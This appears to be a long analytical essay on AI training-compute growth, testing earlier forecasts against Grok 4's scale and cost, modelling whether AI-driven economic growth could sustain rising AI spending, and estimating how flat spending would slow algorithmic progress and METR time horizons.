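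Lohn and Musser also used deliberately low prices. Developers usually get only 30 to 50% of a chip's top speed, and Lohn and Musser thought GPT-3 had probably cost about $4.6 million. Using that higher cost would make each date five months earlier.

The brief is wrong that Apollo cost 2.2% of GDP a year. Its source, the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), gives 2.2% as Apollo's share of federal spending in its peak year. Apollo's share of GDP that year was 0.4%, which would be about $82 billion instead of $450 billion. The trend line would have reached that amount in early 2024, eight months sooner, so the error hardly affects the argument.

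Lohn and Musser separately estimated the supply of chips. Nvidia was selling about 75 million graphics chips a year. They assumed that 37% went to data centres, because data centres brought in 37% of the company's revenue, and added other makers' chips to get a total of about 35 million data-centre chips a year. By December 2025, the trend would require all of these chips in every data centre to work on a single model for three years. Ten times as many chips would delay that point by only a year.

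One forecast was that the trend in compute growth would break within two or three years, and might already have broken. GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the 20,000 petaFLOPS-days that the trend implied for its release date.

### The trend and the largest known run

By mid-2025 the largest known training run was far below the line. The 42 months from the end of 2021 contain 42/3.4 = 12.35 doublings, and 2^12.35 is about 5,200. The largest model would therefore have used

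10^6 petaFLOPS-days × 5,200 × 8.64 × 10^19 = 4.5 × 10^29 FLOP

Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the trend overshot it by a factor of 900.

The gap is even wider in dollars. At $450 per petaFLOPS-day, the model on the trend line would have cost $2.3 trillion, or almost 8% of US GDP. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. It reached this figure both by pricing 246 million hours of H100 use at rental rates and by adding up the cost of power and of wear on purchased chips. Both methods rely on xAI's often vague public statements about the size of the run.

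Some developer may have trained a larger model in secret, but nobody could have trained one 900 times larger. Training one that large at Grok 4's efficiency would have taken 221 billion H100-hours. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* puts all the chips sold through 2025 at 20.2 million H100-equivalents, and all of them running nonstop would have needed 15 months to finish the training.

Compute still grew fast. From GPT-3 in mid-2020 to Grok 4, the compute used to train the largest models rose about 1,600-fold, or by a factor of 4.3 a year. According to Epoch AI, the first model above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, in February 2025. Lohn and Musser's trend line reached that level in January 2022, about three years earlier.

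On the median estimate Carey used, simulating a human brain for the eighteen years of childhood would take about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. He expected the largest experiments to reach that amount within three and a half years if growth continued. Grok 4's training compute came close seven years after he wrote.

### When the trend broke, and why

Lohn and Musser were right that the trend would break, but it seems to have broken earlier than they thought. They wrote that compute had continued to double every 3.4 months "more or less uninterrupted" from AlexNet to GPT-3. But GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which had used 1,860 petaFLOPS-days by Carey's figure more than two and a half years earlier. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months from AlphaGo Zero, the record would have passed a million petaFLOPS-days by the time GPT-3 appeared. Their trend line gives 20,000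 for that date because it runs far below AlphaGo Zero, which was unusually large for its time.

So the fast growth probably ended before OpenAI described it or soon afterwards, and Brockman's forecast of five more years failed almost at once. Epoch AI later looked for a slowdown and placed it between late 2016 and mid-2019, which is consistent with this.

Cost would eventually have stopped the trend. Even at Grok 4's much lower price per operation, a model 900 times larger than Grok 4 would have cost about $440 billion, more than twice the most that Carey thought the US government would pay. But a spending ceiling can't explain why growth slowed when it did, because GPT-3 cost a few million dollars and even Grok 4 cost only a fortieth of Carey's $20 billion limit for a private company. Developers may have doubted that a much larger run would be worth its price, which is a less rigid limit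 than the ones in these forecasts.

Part of the early growth was also a one-time catch-up. AlexNet was trained on two graphics cards made for video games. Researchers could increase compute many times over just by using equipment that large companies already owned. Once the biggest projects were running on thousands of specialised chips, further growth required new chips and new buildings.

Compute became cheaper much faster than Lohn and Musser expected. They reported that its price had not fallen since 2017 and that the savings from less precise arithmetic were nearly used up. Compute for Grok 4 cost about $85 per petaFLOPS-day, less than a fifth of the price they used, although comparing a list price with a later rental rate exaggerates the fall. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, less precise arithmetic increased power efficiency eightfold over ten years. Lohn and Musser's main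 conclusion still holds despite this error because it hardly depends on the price.

The world's supply of chips would also have stopped the trend by 2025, as the 15-month calculation shows. Lohn and Musser's estimate of that supply was much too high. They had warned that it was probably too high, since data-centre chips cost more than gaming chips and 37% of revenue therefore buys fewer than 37% of the units. They assumed 105 million chips, three years' supply, each performing 163 trillion operations a second. Together, these would have had about one and a half times the useful speed of all the AI chips sold through 2025.

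Yet a chip shortage did not keep the largest run so small. Individual companies had to wait for chips, but the ones they had could have supported a larger run. Together, all the chips sold through 2025 could have done Grok 4's training in about twelve hours. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*, calculated that by December 2025 one data centre could complete more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so three months at that site could have completed a run more than twice as large as Grok 4's.

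The brief called **communication between chips** "arguably the main impediment" to larger models. Its example was Megatron-Turing NLG, a 2021 language model from Nvidia and Microsoft. Each copy of the model filled 280 chips, and training used 4,480. Every chip had to pass its results to others, and some experts doubted that developers could spread the work over many more chips, but developers have since done so. According to Epoch AI, xAI first had a site with the computing power of 200,000 H100s in February 2025. Training Grok 4 would have taken about seven weeks on that many H100s and more than six years on 4,480.

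### Whether progress came to rely less on compute

Lohn and Musser's third claim has proved the least accurate. They expected progress to depend much more on better algorithms and task-specific models than on "massive increases in compute usage". They advised governments to concentrate on training and attracting researchers instead of trying to outspend rivals on computing power.

Developers continued to increase their compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, reports that training compute for the leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020 and that training costs are growing by a factor of 3.5 a year. OpenAI expected its data-centre capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI.

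Garfinkel also seems to have been too pessimistic about AI progress. Compute growth slowed, as he predicted, but AI progress did not. Scores on Epoch's index of model capabilities have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Garfinkel had inferred from OpenAI's very fast compute trend that each increase in compute brought little improvement. Compute has since grown much more slowly than that trend, and systems have still improved a great deal, so by the same reasoning each increase must have brought more improvement than he inferred.

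The brief was more accurate about individual training runs. In September 2026, more than a year after Grok 4's release, its training run was still the largest known. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some suspect that it lacked improvements in method that other companies had made.

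But developers have needed large amounts of compute to find better algorithms, which Lohn and Musser treated as an alternative to more compute. This has been true even when the final training run was fairly small. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that companies were putting large amounts of compute into experiments to discover which training methods work best.

The brief also underestimated algorithmic progress. It cited evidence that by 2018 researchers could match AlexNet's performance with a twenty-fifth of the computation. That is an improvement of 1.7 times a year, whereas Epoch now estimates a threefold yearly improvement for language models. The two figures measure different kinds of AI, so they don't show that algorithmic progress sped up.

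### The 2022 projection of a return to Moore's law

Later in 2022, Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla made a projection from a much larger set of models. Their data showed training compute doubling about every 20 months before deep learning took off, and about every six months afterwards. They asked when growth would return to the slower pace, at which compute grows only because hardware improves.

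They repeated Carey's calculation with the new growth rate and got three possible times.

| Scenario | Time for the price of compute to fall tenfold | Fast growth can last | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow hardware progress | 12 years | 8 years, to about 2030 | 75% |
| Moderate progress, with some gain from specialised chips | 7 years | 12 years, to about 2034 | 20% |
| Fast progress, with large gains from specialised chips | 4 years | 18 years, to about 2040 | 5% |

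The three researchers chose the weights using their own judgement. In their simulations, growth slows gradually because it blends the fast and slow rates, and the weight on the fast rate declines until it reaches one half at the chosen date. They stressed that they were extending past trends, not giving their best guess about the future.

The median projection for 2025 was 8 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range from 2 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. This was accurate at the start of the year, when no known model had passed 10^26, but by July Grok 4 had been trained with 3.6 times the top of the range. The median for 2030 is about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, with a range from 5 × 10^26, which Grok 4 has already reached, to 3 × 10^29. The upper end is slightly above the 2 × 10^29 that Epoch AI considered feasible in its 2024 study.

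Hardware has improved faster than in the most heavily weighted scenario. Computing power per dollar is growing 49% a year, so the price of a given amount of computing power falls tenfold in 5.8 years, a rate between those of the moderate and fast scenarios. If that continues, the same budget will support fast compute growth for longer.

It is too early to test the forecast dates. Epoch reports fivefold annual growth since 2020, which shows no return to a 20-month doubling, but a six-year average could hide a recent slowdown. At that rate, the record should have risen about 6.5-fold between July 2025 and September 2026, yet no new record is known from that period. Developers disclose so little that outsiders could not tell a real slowdown from a run of unpublished records.

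In 2018, Carey's method implied that the cost of the largest training run would reach 1% of US GDP in 2022 or 2023. The same method now gives 2030 if the cost starts at Grok 4's $490 million and grows 3.5 times a year, since it would then take ln(622)/ln(3.5) = 5.1 years to reach 1% of GDP, about $305 billion. Growth may be slower. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's data to show that the cost of the most expensive known run rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or about doubled each year. At that pace, the cost would not reach 1% of GDP until late 2034. The projected date moved back by seven years or more mainly because spending on the largest runs grew much more slowly than Carey's trend.

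## Whether AI could raise its own ceiling

If AI spending keeps growing 70% a year while world output grows 5%, it will exceed all of world output in 2036. This calculation leaves out any effect AI might have on economic growth. If AI made output grow much faster, the ceiling on spending would rise too, and companies could spend far more on chips each year without taking a larger share of world output.

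### A ceiling that moves

A moving ceiling changes the logistic equation in one place, where K(t) replaces the fixed K:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K(t))

Spending, N, rises as long as the ceiling, K(t), stays above it. Suppose the ceiling grows at a steady rate k. If k is less than r, spending catches up until it reaches a fraction 1 − k/r of the ceiling, and then both grow at the rate k. If k is at least r, spending never catches up and can keep growing at close to its initial rate.

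In the table, r is based on spending growth of 70% a year, and the ceiling is assumed to be a fixed share of output. The last column leaves out damping, with spending assumed to keep growing 70% a year.

| Yearly growth of output | Where spending settles, as a share of the ceiling | Years for AI to go from 1% to 10% of output |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 4.8 |
| 10% | 82% | 5.3 |
| 30% | 51% | 8.6 |
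| 70% | never catches up | never |

If AI spending grows 70% a year, output must also grow 70% a year to keep AI's share of it constant. World output would rise from $128 trillion to $218 trillion in the first year and to about $1,800 trillion after five. The fastest-growing East Asian economies of the twentieth century peaked at about 12% a year. Even if the economy grew 30% a year, AI spending would reach 10% of output less than four years later than it otherwise would.

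The ceiling also has to rise because of AI. Suppose spending is now a tenth of its ceiling, and every 1% rise in spending lifts the ceiling by a per cent. Spending can then grow by a factor of

10^(1/(1 − a))

before the two meet. With a = 0 that is tenfold, and with a = 0.5 it is 100-fold. With a = 0.9 it is ten billion, which is a limit in name only. The limit disappears altogether once a reaches 1.

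Standard economics gives a rough value for a. A firm that minimises its costs buys an input until the percentage gain in output from using 1% more equals the input's share of costs. AI's share of world output is about 1%, so a is now about 0.01. This estimate excludes AI's discoveries and any benefits its sellers can't charge for. The value of a would rise if AI took over work that now earns a much larger share of income.

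### The case for explosive growth

Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) examines whether world output could grow more than 30% a year before 2100. His argument depends on which inputs to production are "accumulable", meaning that more output leads to more of the input. Machines are accumulable because people can invest part of their output in building more. For most of history people were too, because more food allowed the population to grow.

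Twice as many factories with twice as many workers would produce twice as much. If researchers also found better designs, every factory could use them, so output would more than double. When machines, people and ideas all accumulate, growth speeds up, unless the difficulty of finding new ideas rises too quickly. Davidson thinks this helps explain why the growth rate of world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%.

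The loop broke around 1880, when families in richer countries began having fewer children as incomes rose. Since 1900, output per person in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2% a year. AI that could replace workers in both production and research would restore the loop, because an economy that produces more can build more computers.

David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, fitted a model of this kind to 12,000 years of data. Its median date for the first year of 30% growth is 2043. Davidson gives that date little weight because the model relies on the assumption that more output still leads to more people. He also cites a survey in which experts expected output per person to grow 2.1% a year to 2100, though nobody had asked them to consider advanced AI. He concludes that explosive growth this century is "plausible but far from certain" and that stagnation is also plausible.

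Faster invention alone would not be enough to sustain the growth in AI spending. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in under ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, they write, while the total cognitive work AI can do is growing more than 500 times faster. A century of growth at 3% a year multiplies output by 19. If that increase took ten years instead, output would grow 34% a year, about half the rate needed to sustain the growth in AI spending.

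### The GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) quantifies how economic output feeds back into AI development. In GATE, investment buys chips and funds research into better chips and algorithms. Together these determine effective compute, which is raw compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. As the effective compute behind the largest model grows, AI can do a larger share of the tasks people are paid for. AI workers then raise output, and the economy reinvests part of that output.

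The model makes a simple assumption about automation. Below a certain level of effective compute, AI automates nothing new. Above it, every tenfold increase automates the same additional share of tasks, until AI can do them all. It also assumes software can replace workers in physical jobs without robots. A single planner chooses how much to invest to give households the best possible consumption over time, so investment doesn't depend on persuading lenders.

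Epoch AI found that economic growth during automation would be 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reported that growth could pass 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated, and 30% a year with 50–70% automated. Potlogea and Ho then added three restraints: developers who capture only part of the value of their research, investors who are unsure how much AI can automate, and workers who never move to new jobs. With these restraints, growth was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, and it became explosive near full automation.

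The model's early predictions are far from reality. On its default settings, output grows 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely, and AI investment in 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Accounting for investors' doubts about returns and their failure to capture the full value lowers that share to about 15%, but actual AI capex in 2026 is below 1%. Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but admit that they can't fully explain the gap. It could just as well mean that the model omits something that holds real investors back. Epoch AI has since said that the model still needs to be calibrated with real-world data.

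GATE makes a much higher ceiling plausible, but even taken at face value, it does not support 70% spending growth for long. An economy that already spends 24% of its output on AI can raise that share at most fourfold. After that, AI investment can grow only as fast as output, which is 12–30% a year in most of these results.

### Weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, accepts that AI could eventually speed up economic growth, but he expects "weak links", the tasks that AI can't yet do, to hold growth back for a long time. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that people now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, yet are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones argues that growth will accelerate only once machines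 take over the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains.

The size of this effect depends on how easily an economy can use more of what AI does cheaply in place of what it can't do. Suppose AI does a fraction f of all tasks in unlimited amounts and at no cost, and the displaced workers spread themselves over the remaining tasks. The work done in the whole economy then rises by a factor of at most

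(1 − f)^(−e)

If every product needs all tasks in fixed proportions, e is 1. GATE's default setting allows some substitution and implies that e is about 2.5.

| Tasks automated | Largest gain, fixed proportions | Years of 70% growth it could support | Largest gain, GATE's default | Years of 70% growth it could support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4× | 0.7 | 2.5× | 1.7 |
| 50% | 2× | 1.3 | 5.8× | 3.3 |
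| 90% | 10× | 4.3 | 345× | 11 |
| 99% | 100× | 8.7 | 120,000× | 22 |

Ten years of 70% growth would require AI to do 99.5% of all tasks with fixed proportions, or a little under 90% on GATE's assumption. Neither side has direct evidence about an economy in which AI does most of the work, so both have to guess e from times when machines did much less of it.

In a preliminary version of *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) looked for that evidence in key sectors of the US economy. They found that within individual tasks, machines' productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers'. The gains from automation come mainly from moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. Automation accounts for about half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's summary of their February talk, *Past Automation and Future AI*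 (2026).

Their projections are correspondingly slow. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quotes their projections that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that people might be able to detect a growth explosion some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to the blog Bayesian Investor (2026). The blogger expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner.

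The timing makes that disagreement less important for AI spending. Economic growth of 13%, or even 30%, that arrives in 2040 would be too late to prevent a slowdown, because AI spending at its present pace would pass 10% of world output in 2031. Faster economic growth could still let spending speed up again later, from a higher base.

### Machines and buildings

Software can be copied in seconds, but an economy also needs factories, power stations and roads. The world has roughly $3 of such capital for every dollar of yearly output. If that ratio stayed the same, growth of 30% a year would require net investment equal to 90% of output, leaving a tenth for everything else, including replacing worn-out equipment. Growth of 70% a year would require 210%, which is impossible. For the economy to grow that fast, AI would first have to make capital several times more productive, perhaps by designing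 better machines or by running existing ones around the clock.

Construction also takes time. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper on the model, gives 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction at a chip factory to production. The whole process for an advanced factory, from deciding to build one to using it, takes four or five years. During construction alone, the output of an economy growing 70% a year would increase by a factor of 2.3 to 3.2. In GATE, the cost of expanding the compute stock rises more than quadratically with the speed of expansion, and about 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

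Measured effects on output have been small so far. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise their firm's output by 0.8% over the next three. Executives may underestimate AI, and firms usually take years to reorganise around a new technology. But three years of 70% annual growth would multiply output almost fivefold, and the survey gives no sign of such growth.

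### Feedback inside AI research

AI could improve itself without waiting for the economy. Better models help researchers find better algorithms, which produce better models from the same chips. Cunningham and his co-authors, nine economists in all, ask when this loop would become strong enough to speed up progress without any growth in compute or staff. They call that a self-sustaining acceleration. It requires that

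return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of algorithms on AI > 1

The first term is the percentage by which algorithms improve when research effort rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third term is 6.5, measured on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score.

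The middle term then has to exceed 1/6.5, or 15%, so each additional point on the index would have to make AI research more than 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reported gains that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. The product of the three terms is therefore about 0.6, and they see signs that it is rising.

A loop whose strength stayed at 0.6 would still make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast in the long run (measured in logarithms) as they would without the feedback, because 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. But they would improve only while staff and compute kept growing. At a strength of 0.9, the multiplier would be ten.

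The conclusion that the loop is below its threshold depends on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithms and other methods together improve tenfold a year. With research effort still tripling, the return to research would then be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, which today's 9% would already exceed. Under another estimate, training algorithms for the largest models improve by a factor of 2.5 a year, which would raise the threshold to 18%. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

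The pace of progress may not show whether AI has crossed the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for improvements, like the one used for epidemics, that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Progress can be fast while this number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate.

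Even a strong research loop would raise the ceiling on spending only if the better models also raised output. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as tuning algorithms, from the broad abilities that most of the economy pays for. AI could improve very quickly at narrow abilities and slowly at broad ones. The research loop may also run out of easy gains. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

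Their model can also be used to estimate how strongly output would have to respond to AI for the wider loop, from AI to output and back to compute, to sustain itself. If research supplies 0.6 of the feedback needed, the economy must supply the other 0.4. If two thirds of research spending goes on compute and one third on staff, each point on the index would have to raise output by about 4%. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, world output would have to grow about 70% a year.

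The loop already works for a single company. A better model brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue rose 3.5-fold between January and August, far more than 4% for each point. But part of that growth comes from taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI argues that once that share stops rising, the leading developers could keep quadrupling their compute each year only if AI dramatically sped up the whole economy.

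### Moore's law and successive S-curves

A technology can also keep improving after each method behind it has reached its limit. For decades chip makers made transistors faster and more efficient by shrinking them. Around 2005 higher clock speeds began to produce too much heat, so designers put several processors on one chip instead. Later they turned transistors on their side, etched them with extreme ultraviolet light and stacked memory beside the processor. The gains from each technique followed something like an S-curve, but the combined gains kept growing roughly exponentially because the next technique was ready in time.

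For price-performance to keep improving exponentially, each new technique must bring about the same percentage gain as the last, after about the same interval. If each one improves price-performance tenfold and arrives 5.8 years after the last, the long-run average is 49% a year, the rate at which AI chips have recently improved. Nothing guarantees that new techniques will arrive this regularly. The airspeed record, for example, stopped rising when nobody wanted to pay for the next engine.

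How much compute a budget buys depends on price-performance, which has kept improving quickly. But people have often mistaken the end of one technique for the end of the overall trend. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* treats a slowdown at Intel as a sign that computing power would soon limit AI, citing a 2015 remark by Intel's chief executive that the company's new generations were coming closer to every two and a half years than every two.

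Price-performance does not lift a limit on spending, however, because it changes what a dollar buys and leaves the number of dollars alone. If AI spending stayed at a constant share of an economy growing 5% a year, and compute per dollar improved by 45% a year, purchases of computing power would grow by

1.05 × 1.45 = 1.52 times a year

That is a doubling every 20 months, compared with every nine months now. People might devote a larger share of output to compute if it became cheaper, but only until that share reached its limit.

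New techniques also cost more to develop each decade. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and three other economists estimated that keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, an increase of about 7% a year. Research spending, like spending on chips, cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely. If it levelled off as a share of output, price-performance would probably improve more slowly, unless AI took over much of the research.

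### Energy and matter

Even if every weak link disappeared and output grew 70% a year, growth would run into physical limits, because chips, factories and power stations use energy and release it as heat. GATE sets its limit by assuming that computers use 1% of the solar energy the Earth receives and that silicon chips are as efficient as they can be. That allows about 2 × 10^38 operations a year. At GATE's rate of 3 × 10^22 operations a year per H100, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could perform about 6 × 10^29 a year.

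Compute could therefore grow more than 300 million-fold before it reached that limit. This would take about 20 years at the present growth rate of 2.6 times a year, and about 47 years at 1.52 times a year.

The whole economy has a similar amount of room to grow. People now use about 6 × 10^20 joules of energy a year. The table shows how long it would take to reach three larger amounts if energy use grew as fast as output.

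| Energy supply | Multiple of present use | Years at 3% growth | Years at 30% | Years at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the sunlight reaching Earth | 90 | 150 | 17 | 8 |
| All the sunlight reaching Earth | 9,000 | 310 | 35 | 17 |
| The Sun's entire output | 2 × 10^13 | 1,040 | 117 | 58 |

Matter would run out on a similar timescale. People extract about 100 billion tonnes of material a year. If that grew 70% a year, within about 37 years they would be extracting the mass of the Earth's crust every year.

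Output can grow faster than energy use, as it has for decades, because people find more efficient methods and buy more services. If this continued, it would postpone all these dates. But if output kept growing on a fixed supply of energy, energy would become a tiny share of its value, and one rich buyer could buy the whole supply for almost nothing. The owners of such a scarce and necessary resource would be unlikely to sell it that cheaply. Computation is tied more closely to energy use than the value of services is, since each operation on an ordinary chip needs some energy.

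Leaving the solar system would not restore exponential growth. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space that people or machines could reach grows at most with the cube of time. A thousand years after setting out, that volume would be growing by only 0.3% a year.

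## What slower growth in compute would do to AI progress

If AI spending levelled off, computing power would keep growing, but more slowly. How much this would slow AI progress depends mainly on the unsettled question of whether researchers can keep improving algorithms at today's pace without rapidly growing compute for their experiments.

### Compute under flat spending

Suppose the computing power that companies add each year has been growing 2.5-fold annually, as Epoch AI estimates it has since 2024, and their spending then stays constant after inflation. Each dollar buys 30% more computing power than it did a year earlier, and owners retire chips after five years. The table sets the amount added in year 0, the last year before spending levels off, at 100.

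| Year | Added | Retired | Stock at end of year | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 165 | 150% |
| 1 | 130 | 3 | 292 | 77% |
| 2 | 169 | 6 | 455 | 56% |
| 3 | 220 | 16 | 659 | 45% |
| 4 | 286 | 40 | 904 | 37% |
| 5 | 371 | 100 | 1,176 | 30% |
| 6 | 483 | 130 | 1,528 | 30% |

If spending stays flat, the stock of compute grows about sevenfold in five years. It would have grown 98-fold if annual additions had kept growing by a factor of 2.5 each year. From year 5 onwards, the stock grows exactly as fast as price-performance.

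A common assumption is that the chips last five years. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, gives 5–6 years for the company's chips, servers and networking equipment, according to Fortune (2026). Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* argues that the useful life is one to three years, because chips wear out and better ones replace them. If owners retired chips after three years, the stock would grow 73% in the first year, 48% in the second and 30% from the third. A shorter life makes growth slow sooner, but to the same eventual rate.

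Price-performance sets that final rate, and 30% is a cautious figure for it. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives that figure, and an older Epoch AI dataset gives a similar rate, with a doubling every 2.46 years. With Epoch AI's estimate of 49% for recent purchases, the stock would grow almost twelvefold in the five years.

### How much compute each gain takes

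Researchers often measure a language model by its loss, which is lower the better the model predicts the next piece of text. Scaling laws relate loss to training compute. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this one:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

C is training compute in FLOP. No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7, but more compute shrinks the other term. Each halving of that term requires multiplying compute by 2^(1/0.155), or about 87.

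The exponent depends on how quickly larger models and more data each reduce the loss. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) derives it. If one part of the loss falls with the number of parameters, N, as N^(−α), another falls with the amount of data, D, as D^(−β), and compute is proportional to N × D, then the best split of compute between parameters and data gives an exponent of αβ/(α + β). Its value is uncertain. Lu's illustration uses 0.063, at which each halving of those two parts of the loss would take about 60,000 times as much compute.

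Loss is hard to translate into useful abilities, but broader measures behave similarly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one capability score and models it as a straight line against the logarithm of training compute, so each equal gain in the score requires multiplying compute by the same factor. If compute grows exponentially, the score rises by the same amount every year. If compute growth slows from 5 times a year to 1.3 times, the yearly gain from compute alone falls to about a sixth of what it was (ln 1.3/ln 5).

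*From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that better algorithms have the same effect as more chips, because they reduce the compute needed for a given result. The next table shows how long an 87-fold increase in effective compute (training compute times algorithmic efficiency) would take, which is enough to halve the reducible part of the loss under the first scaling law. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency currently triples each year.

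| What happens to algorithms | Compute growing 5× a year | Compute growing 1.3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| They keep improving 3× a year | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| Their progress slows in proportion to compute | 1.7 years | 10.1 years |
| They stop improving | 2.8 years | 17.0 years |

With flat spending, the gain takes about twice as long if algorithms keep improving at their present pace, and six times as long if their progress slows along with compute.

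### Whether better algorithms depend on more compute

Researchers disagree widely about how fast algorithms improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) lists estimates from 3 to 60 times. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.6-fold a year. All these estimates come from years in which compute was growing fast, so they can't show directly what would happen if that growth slowed.

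Slower growth in compute would probably slow AI progress somewhat, because researchers test new methods by training models with them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent 90% of its research and development compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs. They report similar proportions at Chinese companies. If experiments stop getting larger and more numerous, discoveries may come more slowly. More researchers, or AI systems doing research, might make up for that by choosing experiments better. A study of how well labour can replace experimental compute was inconclusive.

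Some measured algorithmic progress may also be the result of growth in compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements one at a time from a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had each saved less than half the compute.

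The larger gains depended on scale. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach an easy loss target, but 29 times less to reach a harder one. When Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues extrapolated to the compute levels of 2023, they could account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from the switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data, both of which help more as models get bigger.

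Suppose a developer adopts the Transformer and never changes its algorithm again. If its training compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, the compute it saves compared with an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, which looks like steady algorithmic progress even though the algorithm hasn't changed. If its training compute grew by a factor of only 1.3 a year, the saving would grow by about 10% a year.

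Slower compute growth could also make new methods of this kind harder to find. A method that helps only at large scale may look useless in a small test, so researchers could overlook it unless they have enough compute to run a larger one.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran their experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters, so the large gains are extrapolated over many orders of magnitude. They also left out reasoning training, which other researchers estimate improves models as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. Their results make it doubtful that algorithms would keep improving threefold a year regardless of compute, but they don't show that algorithmic progress must slow in proportion to compute growth.

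### A forecast for METR's task lengths

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what would happen if algorithms did depend entirely on compute. They forecast METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, using two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. F converts effective compute, A × C, into task length. E is the compute used for experiments, and λ measures how much a larger E speeds up research. The exponent β measures how much harder further improvements are to find as A rises. If E stays constant, algorithms keep improving, but at a falling percentage rate. That rate can hold steady only if E grows exponentially, in which case the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

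Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at a roughly constant rate from 2019 to 2025. Combined with the model, this implies that the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to compute's, so if compute took twice as long to double, the time horizon would too. OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons have grown at almost the same rate, so if spending stayed flat and compute grew 30% a year, time horizons would double about every 2.6 years instead of every seven months.

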